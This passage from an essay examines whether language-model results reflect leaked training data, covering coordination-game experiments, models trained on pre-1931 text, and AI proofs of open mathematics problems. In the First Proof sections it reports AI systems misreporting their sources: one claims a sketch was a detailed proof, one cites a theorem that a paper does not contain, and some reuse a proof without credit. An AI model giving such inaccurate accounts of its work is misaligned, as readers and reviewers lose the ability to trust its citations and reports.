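Barrie and Törnberg objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the models might have been reproducing their training data. Social scientists have published many studies of coordination games, in which players do best by making the same choice. A model that recognized the game would have learned from its training data that players should repeat a successful choice and that such games usually end in agreement.

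Barrie and Törnberg tested whether 14 models recognize the game by giving them the rules and questioning each model ten times. They asked whether the setup resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most of the models usually identified a coordination game and said that players should repeat a successful choice. They were less reliable in predicting that everyone would converge on one choice, though many did. GPT-4.1 named the coordination game but not the "naming game", the specific model of convention formation behind the experiment.

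Barrie and Törnberg wrote in their May 2025 abstract that leakage explained the results better. In the title of the July version, they make the more defensible claim that the two explanations predict the same observations. Agreement is about equally probable under both explanations, so by the earlier formula for the value of a success, observing it favours neither.

The models' answers are good evidence that they had learned about coordination games, but weak evidence that they used this knowledge while playing. Hagendorff and colleagues warn against relying on what models report about themselves, and *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that such reports diverge from actual behaviour. Barrie and Törnberg let the models discuss theory at length, whereas in the original experiment, Flint Ashery and colleagues made the models give their choice before any reasons and limited the output to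 six tokens. A model that can write an essay on coordination games may not use that knowledge when it produces a single letter.

Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the experiment's code made agents keep only the last word on which they had matched, so repeating it was trivial. The experiment's authors defended this rule as a standard part of the naming game. According to their original paper, though, each model saw the full list of letters every time. The Llama 3.1 groups could not have abandoned Q if agents could only repeat their last successful letter.

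### Which results recall could predict

Flint Ashery and colleagues answered the main objection in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against one person or a whole population. The models always answered one person, so they were not recalling how populations behave. Also, if every pair stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would stick to different letters, and the group would never agree.

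A simple calculation supports the second point. Suppose there are two letters, M and Q, and every agent repeats its letter after a success and switches after a failure. When an agent about to play M meets one about to play Q, both fail and both switch, so the pair still contains one of each. The number of agents playing M therefore never changes, and the group never agrees unless every agent starts with the same letter.

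Llama 3.1 followed this rule closely at first. With two letters, the rule means choosing whatever the last partner chose, and it predicts about 98% of the model's second moves. By Holtzman and colleagues' measure, the rule removes about 0.88 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about those moves. Agreement must therefore have come from the moves that broke the rule and from how agents handled longer records.

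But the calculation doesn't fully rule out recall. A player who knows game theory might choose the letter that recent partners had played most often, and a group of such players would usually reach agreement. A group of very simple programs with no training would usually agree too. Flint Ashery and colleagues compared their groups with a mathematical model of such programs and found that it followed a similar course. Agreement alone is therefore poor evidence of anything special about language models.

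The choice of letter is harder to explain by recall, because no published study reports that groups prefer M to Q. The preference appears in Llama 3.1's third move. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, an agent chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The two figures would be equal if the model treated the letters as interchangeable. The preference is "collective" only in the sense that it doesn't appear until an agent has a history of play. The researchers measured it in single agents by giving each one such a history.

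Post-training did not create this kind of preference. The researchers also tested the base version of Llama 3.1, with two random six-character strings in place of the letters. It chose one string 50.6% of the time initially and 63.0% of the time after one round of play.

The experiments with committed minorities are less decisive than the reply suggests. It argues that a model following a script would have ignored the committed agents. That refutes only a very rigid kind of recall, since anyone who understands coordination games would switch after repeatedly losing points. Only Claude's tipping point, about 21% for both letters, is close to the 25% found in people, although the reply describes the tipping points as matching human experiments. Those of the Llama models range from zero to 67%. However, recall can't predict that the tipping point depends on which letter the group started with.

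Spontaneous switching is the strongest counterexample. Every Llama 3.1 agent in those groups began with a record of only successes with Q. Most models advised Barrie and Törnberg to repeat a successful choice, but Llama 3.1's groups moved away from Q. This may be because agents strayed from Q slightly more often than from M. After two successes with Q, an agent chose M 1.1% of the time, while after two successes with M, it chose Q 0.1% of the time. Each departure lowers both players' scores and may lead the partner to change too.

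| Result | Could recall of published research predict it? |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat a successful letter | Yes |
| The group agrees on one letter | Yes, and so could a simple program without training |
| A large enough committed minority overturns the convention | Yes, if agents respond to repeated failures |
| The group prefers M to Q | No |
| The size of the minority needed depends on the letter | No |
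| Llama 3.1 abandons Q without any outside pressure | No, recall predicts the opposite |

The results in the last three rows count against the idea that the models were replaying known experiments. But they are hardly signs of a sophisticated social ability, since they all come from a quirk in how a model treats certain letters. The quirk probably comes from training, but a result can depend on the training data without being a copy of anything in it.

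The two sides also used different standards for emergence. For Flint Ashery and colleagues, a convention is emergent if it arises from local interactions without central direction, whatever the agents already know. A market price can emerge in this sense even if all the traders understand economics. Barrie and Törnberg objected to the claim that the models had developed the behaviour spontaneously, and whether that is true depends on the models' training data.

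The original experiment took some precautions against familiarity with the game, such as using two rewritten sets of instructions and replacing letters with random strings. These changes disguise the game but leave its rules intact, so the remembered advice still works. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a completely new game, though they acknowledge that it is hard to find one from which researchers can still learn something about society. It would be easier to alter the test so that repeating a successful letter loses points.

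Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that leakage can spoil other experiments, such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and, if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. In informal trials of the game in early 2024, most models cited published research as the basis for their choices. A model can reproduce the game's well-known result from memory, but a choice between equivalent letters has no such result.

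### Experiments with unpublished results

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing a model on experiments whose results were not public when its developers trained it. *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* sets the standard that the training data should contain no results from the experiment that the model is simulating, but acknowledges that this is hard to enforce when someone else has trained the model.

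Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), came close to meeting the standard. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants. In a typical experiment of this kind, researchers show each person one of several messages at random and then ask everyone the same question. A message's effect is how much it changes the average answer.

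For each experiment, the team had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each message. They calculated the effects from the simulated answers as they would from real ones, and compared them with the 476 effects measured in people. The correlation was 0.85, where 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the real effects, and human forecasters did no better.

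The later published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlations remained high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff. GPT-4 can't have recalled those results, unless they were in the small amount of later material in its training data.

This design has an advantage over most fresh tests because nobody, including the researcher, knows the result of an experiment on people until they have taken part. Someone who writes a new mathematics problem knows the answer and may have adapted the problem from an old one.

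The model may still have been trained on accounts of many similar experiments, much as human experts read about them. The results therefore support the fairly narrow claim that GPT-4 had learned enough about Americans' opinions to predict the average outcome of new experiments of a familiar type.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predictions were the right size. If three messages changed opinions by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicted 2, 4 and 6, the correlation would be perfect although every prediction was double the true effect. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. Its predictions also correlated less strongly with the results of a second collection of 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments at once, but the correlations were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

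### Where the comparison with organisms fails

An animal's unknown past rarely matters in the laboratory, because a wild crow has never seen the puzzle box. But a language model's training data may include the instructions for a test, its results and explanations of those results. Several studies found that older models made many of the same errors of judgement as people, while newer models mostly did not. Hagendorff and colleagues point out that the newer models may reason better, or their training data may have included the tests. Researchers could rule out the second explanation for a model trained only on text that predates the tests, but the leading models are trained on recent text.

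Human subjects have sometimes read the research too. Barrie and Törnberg cite a finding that economics students are more likely than others to make the choices that economic theory predicts. Psychologists can deal with this by recruiting people who have not studied the subject. Researchers cannot do the same with GPT-4, because there is no copy of it that was trained without game theory.

A psychologist who tests 100 people learns something about how people vary, but running one model 100 times is closer to testing one person 100 times. The runs show how consistent that model is but don't show how other models would behave. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran many groups, but they studied only four models, and the size of the minority needed to change a convention differed across the four.

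Developers also change their models in ways that have no equivalent in the study of animals. Holtzman and colleagues list five advantages that models should have over organisms:

- Researchers can record the model's complete state.
- They know exactly how one state leads to the next.
- They can repeat an experiment exactly.
- They can alter a copy without harming the original.
- They can observe the model without influencing it.

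Almost all of these advantages disappear when the researcher can reach the model only through a company's service. The last is affected most, because companies often correct a behaviour they dislike without announcing it. A researcher who publicizes a strange result may therefore cause it to vanish before anyone can repeat the test, a difficulty that researchers who study rats do not face.

A well-designed experiment can withstand some changes to the model. If a tester alternates between two conditions on the same day, a change is unlikely to affect only one of them, so the comparison remains valid for the model as it was then, though it may not be valid for a model with the same name six months later.

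### Which research aims a closed model can serve

Michaelov and colleagues describe three problems with research on closed models. The first, which they call the versioning problem, is that a tester can't be sure today's model is the one somebody tested last month. Scores on a test of recognizing prime numbers differed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can check the finding. A provider could solve the problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available and giving credible assurances that they had not changed. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that did all three.

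The credit assignment problem is that an outsider can't tell which part of a system is responsible for a result. A language model connected to a calculator does better at arithmetic, but the improvement is little evidence of the language model's own ability. A subtler cause of the problem is that providers generally don't disclose how the system picks each word from the probabilities the model computes.

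The information restriction problem arises because a closed model usually returns only text. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model can distinguish possible events from impossible ones, using a story in which Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. Leaves would be an unusual choice but would work, while water would not. With a downloadable model, the researcher can check whether "leaves" gets a higher probability than "water", even if neither is the model's first choice. With a closed model, the researcher can usually only ask the model which is better, which also tests its ability to answer questions.

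Michaelov and colleagues then consider which research aims each kind of model can serve:

| Aim | Closed model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Yes | Yes |
| Producing possible solutions that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring what a model does | Only if the versioning problem is solved | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only if the versioning and credit assignment problems are solved | Yes |
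| Explaining behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes, but may also require the training data or code |

They also accept closed models in research on how people use AI products, because that research is about the products themselves. For all other research, they recommend that researchers state whether their claims go beyond a single occasion. A claim that a model has an ability does go beyond a single occasion, even if the researchers never mention the future.

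Their advice is sensible for general claims, but readers can easily take the table too strictly. Hewitt and colleagues measured GPT-4 at a particular time, and later changes to the model do not make their result false. The published version also reports high correlations for prominent downloadable models, which other researchers can keep and retest. A finding first made on a closed model becomes much more secure when it also holds for downloadable ones.

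Hidden training data is separate from the three problems. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran Llama 2 on their own hardware, with a known version and no hidden instructions, yet Barrie and Törnberg's objection applies equally to Llama 2 and Claude. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to choose, where possible, models whose developers also publish the training data.

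## Models whose training data is known

If the training data is public, or if researchers chose it themselves, they can search it for the material that critics suspect and check whether the model does better on tasks where the data contains more of it. They can also train a model without that material and test what it can still do. Work on Olmo 3, including the search for near copies and the tests with random rewards, depended on this kind of access.

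### Common numbers and rare ones

Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for the sums used to test its arithmetic. They found few of them written out in forms such as "36 + 17 =", and concluded that the model was probably not repeating memorized answers.

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, and counted how often each number appears in it. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher on problems containing the most common tenth of numbers than on problems containing the rarest tenth.

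Knowing that 36 is a common number doesn't help anyone calculate 36 × 17, so a solver with a general method should do about as well on 37 × 17. Razeghi and colleagues therefore recommended that researchers not claim a model can reason until they have shown that its success is robust to such effects of the training data.

Their result is evidence against the models using a fully general method, but it doesn't show that they had memorized the answers. Common numbers may be easier to calculate with. A model might also have a method that works better on familiar numbers, as GPT-4 added more reliably in base 10 than in base 9. The models were small by today's standards, and the study covered only numerical tasks. Researchers have to change the training text to find out whether some part of it produces an ability.

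### Taking the translations out

Briakou and colleagues removed the translations from the training text of small versions of PaLM, then the other passages that mixed languages, and finally everything not in English. Each time, they replaced what they removed with other text to keep the amount of training the same. The BLEU scores below are again for translating into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt.

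| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No passages that mix languages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Surprisingly, the larger model could still translate after training on text filtered to be English, partly because the sorting software made mistakes and let some other languages through. It could translate only languages written in the Latin alphabet, which resemble English more closely. Briakou and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of such faint clues. If so, a filter that keeps a small model from learning a subject may not work for a large one.

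Two model sizes are too few to extrapolate a trend to the full PaLM. The 8-billion-parameter model was also probably undertrained, because its training used no more examples than the smaller model's.

Searching the data also showed that earlier tests had underestimated PaLM. Researchers usually asked for a translation by writing the language's English name and a colon, as in "French:". Briakou and colleagues found that people in the training data also labelled translations with the language's own name, as in "Français:". With these native-name labels, the full PaLM translated from English into the correct language 97% of the time instead of 69%, and translation quality rose from 31 to 45 on chrF, a 100-point scale. The labels made no difference once the prompt contained five worked examples, so PaLM already had the ability and the usual prompt had failed to elicit it.

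### A model trained on text from before 1931

Removing every trace of a subject from web text is hard, but a model trained only on text older than the subject should contain no trace of it. Telling a modern model to behave as if it were 1930 is not a substitute, because *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that this does not reliably remove later knowledge.

In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They stopped at the end of 1930 because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States.

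Talkie's developers also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The twin had the same design and used the same amount of computation, so differences between the two models should come from the training text. Talkie did worse than the twin on average on standard benchmarks, but about as well on basic language understanding and numeracy. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

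Poor transcription probably explains some of the remaining gap. Everything in talkie's training data began on paper, and conventional scanning software garbles old print. In a controlled experiment, models trained on such transcriptions performed 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Software based on modern AI models is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserted modern facts into the old texts.

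### Learning Python from a few examples

Levine and colleagues used this approach to test whether a model whose training text didn't mention digital computers could learn to program. They tested several pairs of old-text and web-trained models of different sizes on HumanEval, the set of Python exercises that ERNIE could reproduce. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. A model had 100 attempts at each exercise and passed if at least one program was correct.

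The models trained on old text did far worse than the web-trained ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct program they wrote was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

The best example is a cipher. The exercise supplies a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, so that *a* becomes *f*, and asks for a function that decodes it. The encoding works as follows:

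1. Convert the letter to a number from 0 for *a* to 25 for *z*.
2. Add 5.
3. If the result is 26 or more, subtract 26, so that *z* wraps around to *e*.
4. Convert the number back to a letter.

The model repeated the encoding line but correctly changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

Their claim may be right, but one changed character in 100 attempts is weak evidence for it. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in 100 attempts 63% of the time. A model that had only learned to copy a nearby program with small variations might also swap a plus for a minus fairly often. It would help to know how often the model made this change, how often it made useless ones, and whether it could reverse other kinds of function.

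Hidden exposure is a much less plausible explanation. People wrote about ciphers and subtraction long before 1931, but nobody wrote Python, so the model must have picked up the notation from the prompt. The result is good evidence that a language model can write very simple programs in a language that did not exist when its training text was written.

### What got past the cutoff

Levine and colleagues found leaks in their own tests of talkie, although they describe models like it as "contamination-free by construction". When asked who was president in 1936, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several of his laws, with some wrong dates. The 13-billion-parameter version had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

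Modern text can get into the training data when a library records the wrong date for a document, or when a later edition adds an introduction or footnotes to an old book. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing telltale modern phrases, but the filter missed some.

Post-training also introduced modern influence. To make a version that could hold a conversation, the team first trained talkie on questions and answers taken from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged its answers during reinforcement learning, and the team finished by training it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After reinforcement learning, the smaller version answered in lists, like a modern web article. Anyone testing talkie for ideas from after 1930 should therefore use the base version, which had none of this training.

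Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to control leakage more strictly. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it from books in Harvard's libraries. In post-training, each answer could use only words from one old passage and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". The team still used modern models. Claude Opus wrote the first 1,000 questions to go with these answers, and people reviewed the questions for modern knowledge.

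Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking several models about 1,744 historical events and having a modern model mark the answers. Strict marking required the correct year and some correct information beyond what was in the question, while relaxed marking dropped the year requirement.

| Model and cutoff | Earlier events recalled: strict / relaxed | Later events recalled: strict / relaxed |
|---|---|---|
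| talkie, conversational version (1930) | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger post-training set (1913) | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 (1900) | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |

TypewriterLM's low recall of later events is not very reassuring, because it also recalled few of the earlier ones. The contrast is much clearer for talkie, which recalled over half of the earlier events by the relaxed standard and about nine of the 1,025 later ones.

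Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a flaw in the library records. The recorded date for a journal or other series may be the year the series began, so later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 could pass the filter.

Both teams also measured each model's surprise at descriptions of events from different years, using the average number of bits needed to predict each byte of text. Surprise rose around the cutoff in both cases. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a model trained on classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, found that such a rise doesn't prove that a model was isolated from later text. It compared surprise at events after 1840 with surprise at events up to 1820, after dividing both by a modern model's surprise at the same events. General-purpose models scored between 0.99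 and 1.01. A model trained on a collection that contained the work used for the test scored 1.09, even though it had no such cutoff. Surprise may therefore rise because a model's training data contains much less about later periods.

Leakage matters more for some claims than for others. A few misdated pages about the United Nations would not teach a model Python, but a single leaked encyclopedia article about a scientific theory could explain why a model seemed to rediscover the theory.

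### Old models on modern tests

A model trained on old text may fail a modern test because the wording is unfamiliar. Luo and colleagues investigated this with HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description from four options. They kept the descriptions of fairly timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of them in the style and setting of an earlier period.

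| Model | Modern wording | Old wording |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL (web text) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern data) | 66.2% | 54.0% |

TypewriterLM improved with the old wording while the modern models got worse, so that wording can't simply have been easier or harder. Each did better in the kind of prose it had been trained on, though talkie's small gain could have been due to chance.

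In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect when they tested talkie and its twin on questions based on English texts from 1831 to 1930. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the right answer and to wrong ones. On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, talkie chose correctly 39.5% of the time and its twin 18.2%. On questions of knowledge and inference, the figures were 44.0% and 34.1%.

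Some of talkie's lead could come from contamination. Underwood and colleagues took many of their texts from the Institutional Data Initiative's collection of digitized books, and Levine and colleagues built on the same organization's work. The model may therefore have been trained on some of the old books used in the benchmark, even though it is isolated from modern benchmarks.

### Attempts to rediscover physics

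Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested the much harder test of training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose a formal version in which an expert committee picks a past breakthrough and the AI system receives only the knowledge available before it. They acknowledge that preparing such a dataset would be difficult.

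*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?") (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) describes an early attempt by Michael Hla, an independent researcher, to get a model called Machina Mirabilis to produce quantum mechanics and relativity. Hla described observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained this effect in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets. The model once came close, answering that light breaks up into many independent pulses, but it usually failed and often just imitated the phrasing of old physics books.

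Even a clear success would have been hard to interpret. The model card for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the basis of Hla's physics models, lists extra training on physics texts from before 1905. Those texts could have discussed energy quanta, which Max Planck introduced in December 1900. According to Luo and colleagues, GPT-1900 was also post-trained on answers that modern models wrote freely. Hla's prompts included Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift who can't tell gravity from acceleration, which was a large part of the insight behind general relativity.

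All of these flaws would have made success easier, so they don't explain the failures. GPT-1900 failed because it was too weak a model to discover relativity. It has 3.29 billion parameters and was initially trained on 22 billion tokens of text. Its base version scored 36.7% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing would give about 25%.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models have a deeper limit, in that they can find patterns in plentiful data and derive consequences from given assumptions but can't invent the new assumptions from which a theory like general relativity starts. Zahavy supports this with the history of relativity, where Einstein had too little data for finding patterns to be enough. Hla's failures fit the argument, but they would be just as likely if the model were merely too small.

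An experiment on orbits comes closer to testing whether a model can find a general law. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues trained a model on data from simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to Zhang Jiaxin, the model learned something from the data but produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. Because the researchers had generated the data, they knew that one simple law explained all of it and that the model had missed it. This is good evidence about that model and training method, but results from a model trained only on orbits may be weak evidence about one also trained on physics textbooks.

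### From small open models to large closed ones

Results from models with known training data are easiest to extend to closed models when they concern what exposure to a kind of text can do. The PaLM experiments show that a small share of the training text can produce much of an ability that nobody set out to teach. It is therefore reasonable to suspect the same effect in a closed model, though its size will differ.

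A small model's failures are harder to generalize to larger models than its successes. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or about 2 × 10²² operations for talkie. That is not much more than older models needed to do better than guessing on MMLU without extra practice, and talkie learned from much messier text. GPT-6 Astra's training text is nearly 40 times as long as talkie's. Talkie's weak programming can't show that a model trained on that much text writes programs only by recalling them.

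Closed models have also had training that talkie lacks, especially reinforcement learning on large numbers of graded problems. If GPT-6 Astra solves a problem that talkie can't, the difference could come from its size, this extra training, cleaner text or having seen the answer. Comparing talkie with its modern twin separates the effect of the text from the effects of size and design, but only for a model of talkie's size. Even then, the two models' training texts differ in several ways at once, including subjects, style and transcription errors.

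A small model's success is easier to generalize to larger models than its failure. If a small model can write a one-line program without having seen Python, exposure to Python isn't necessary for that task, and a larger model of the same kind could probably do it too. Such a result refutes the claim that language models can only repeat programs they have seen. It doesn't show how a closed model produced a particular program, because a model that could work out the answer may have remembered it instead.

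Larger models trained on old text would narrow the gap. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training a model at the level of GPT-3 and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train one similar to the original ChatGPT. But the supply of text from before 1931 is limited, and even a trillion tokens would be less than a tenth of the number OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra. An experiment at the scale of the leading closed models would have to use modern text with one subject removed, and only a few companies could afford to run it.

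## Solutions to problems that nobody had solved

An outsider can't search a closed model's training data, but can be confident that the data didn't contain the solution to a problem nobody had solved. A model that solves such a problem can't have copied the answer. It is also very unlikely to have guessed it, because every step of a long proof has to be right.

In the earlier formula for the value of a success, the chance of succeeding without the ability is therefore close to zero. A single success is strong evidence of the ability, and outsiders can accept it as an existence proof even when the model is closed.

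This reasoning shows only that the training data lacked the finished solution. Proofs rely partly on published results, and the training data may have contained every result the model's proof uses. The reasoning also requires that nobody had already solved the problem, and an OpenAI executive was wrong about that in October 2025.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom had always found it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved. The site lists 1,217 problems, and Epoch AI counts 652 of them as unsolved.

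eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, and The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated this. Bloom called it "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

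Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet. That is roughly right, although finding a forgotten solution in an obscure paper is useful work. Mistaking a retrieved answer for a new one is a different problem from hidden exposure in training. A model that can search the web may find a solution published after its training cutoff, so a tester who allows searching has to check the literature up to the day of the test.

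OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when one of its internal models settled Erdős's unit distance problem from 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured that the number grows hardly any faster than *n*. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, explains that the model refuted this with arrangements that have about *n*^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is around 10⁻³⁸. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. This time, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI published supporting remarks by mathematicians, including Bloom, alongside its announcement.

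Before counting a problem as unsolved, researchers now commonly ask specialists about it or have AI models search for an earlier solution. Neither check can rule out a forgotten paper. The risk of missing one is much smaller for a famous problem than for an obscure one, because anyone who had solved a famous problem would have had good reason to announce it.

### Research questions with unpublished answers

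Eleven mathematicians started a project called First Proof to test models on research questions whose answers they knew but had never published. In February 2026, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented ten questions from their own work, each of which they had answered with a proof of about five pages or less. They put encrypted answers online and published the key about a week later.

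Their own trials showed how easily published material can still help. Martin Hairer had posted a brief sketch of a proof on his homepage. GPT-5.2 Pro's answer quoted the note and wrongly stated that it contained a detailed proof. On Tammy Kolda's question, about a large system of equations, the best AI solution was faster than her own and used an insight she had missed. She searched for it and found the main idea in an older paper, which the AI solution had not cited.

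For the second batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organizers ran the tests themselves. They tried candidate problems on several models through a service that retained no data, and dropped two after the models cited published results that largely settled them. Thirty experts then graded the final solutions without knowing which system had written each one. At least one of the four systems passed on seven of the ten problems, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on five.

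The referees' reports are more informative than the totals:

- Problem 2 resembled one that its author, Richard Schwartz, had already solved in print. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and two of them kept his labels B, T, D and H without citing him.
- On Problem 5, about an equation with random disturbances, a system called ProofCouncil produced a proof that the referees considered correct and novel. It used a published tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, in a different way from the human solution and proved a slightly stronger result along the way.
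- On Problem 4, in geometry, no system made substantial progress. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro "quoted" a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, from a paper that contains no such theorem.

The systems did best on problems structurally similar to published results, as one would expect if the objection were right, but Problem 5 is a clear exception.

In October 2026 the organizers tested five systems on ten new problems. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. The scores below come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), and the information about the models comes from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

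| System | Main models used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (academic team) | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege left five problems unanswered because the organizers had introduced negative marks for wrong answers. Every problem was solved by at least one system. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's training data ends on 6 August, two months before the organizers released the human solutions.

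First Proof (2026) reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. Readers rely on citations to see which parts of a proof are borrowed. When citations are missing and the training data is secret, a specialist has to identify the borrowed parts from memory.

First Proof's questions are small compared with famous open problems. Most of the first ten were steps towards larger theorems, and mathematicians had already answered all ten, so the models could start from the fact that an answer of moderate length existed. But the organizers chose the questions in advance and published the failures, which companies rarely do when they announce a breakthrough.

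### Three famous problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from definitions and earlier results. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers and revised 14 within a day. The three withdrawn papers contained a sign error and had no Lean proof.

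The release included a method for multiplying matrices (square tables of numbers) with an exponent of 9/4. On 24 November, OpenAI's model proved that no method can have a lower exponent.

Four days before that, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had proposed in 1859. It states that certain zeros of a function closely connected with prime numbers all lie on one line, which limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that an AI system had already proved that the zeros are at most 3/8 from the line. The full proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026) thinks is probably more than people have ever written, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's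 most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026). The model constructed "exotic" spheres, spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a Lean proof. Grigori Perelman's proof of 2002–2003 settled a different question, the original Poincaré conjecture.

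Unlike contest problems, all three had remained unsolved for decades despite specialists' efforts. But a Lean proof establishes only that a theorem is true. Mathematicians have to understand the proof to find out how much of its reasoning is new.

### What was new in the matrix result

Of these results, the first half of the matrix theorem is the one mathematicians have explained best. The ordinary way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a shortcut:

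1. Cut each matrix into four equal blocks. Ordinary multiplication then requires eight multiplications of blocks.
2. Combine the blocks by addition and subtraction so that seven multiplications are enough.
3. Use the same trick to multiply the blocks, then the blocks within them, and so on.

This brings the total down to about *n*^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can approach. The last column below shows how much the work grows when *n* doubles.

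| Exponent | Where it comes from | Growth in work |
|---|---|---|
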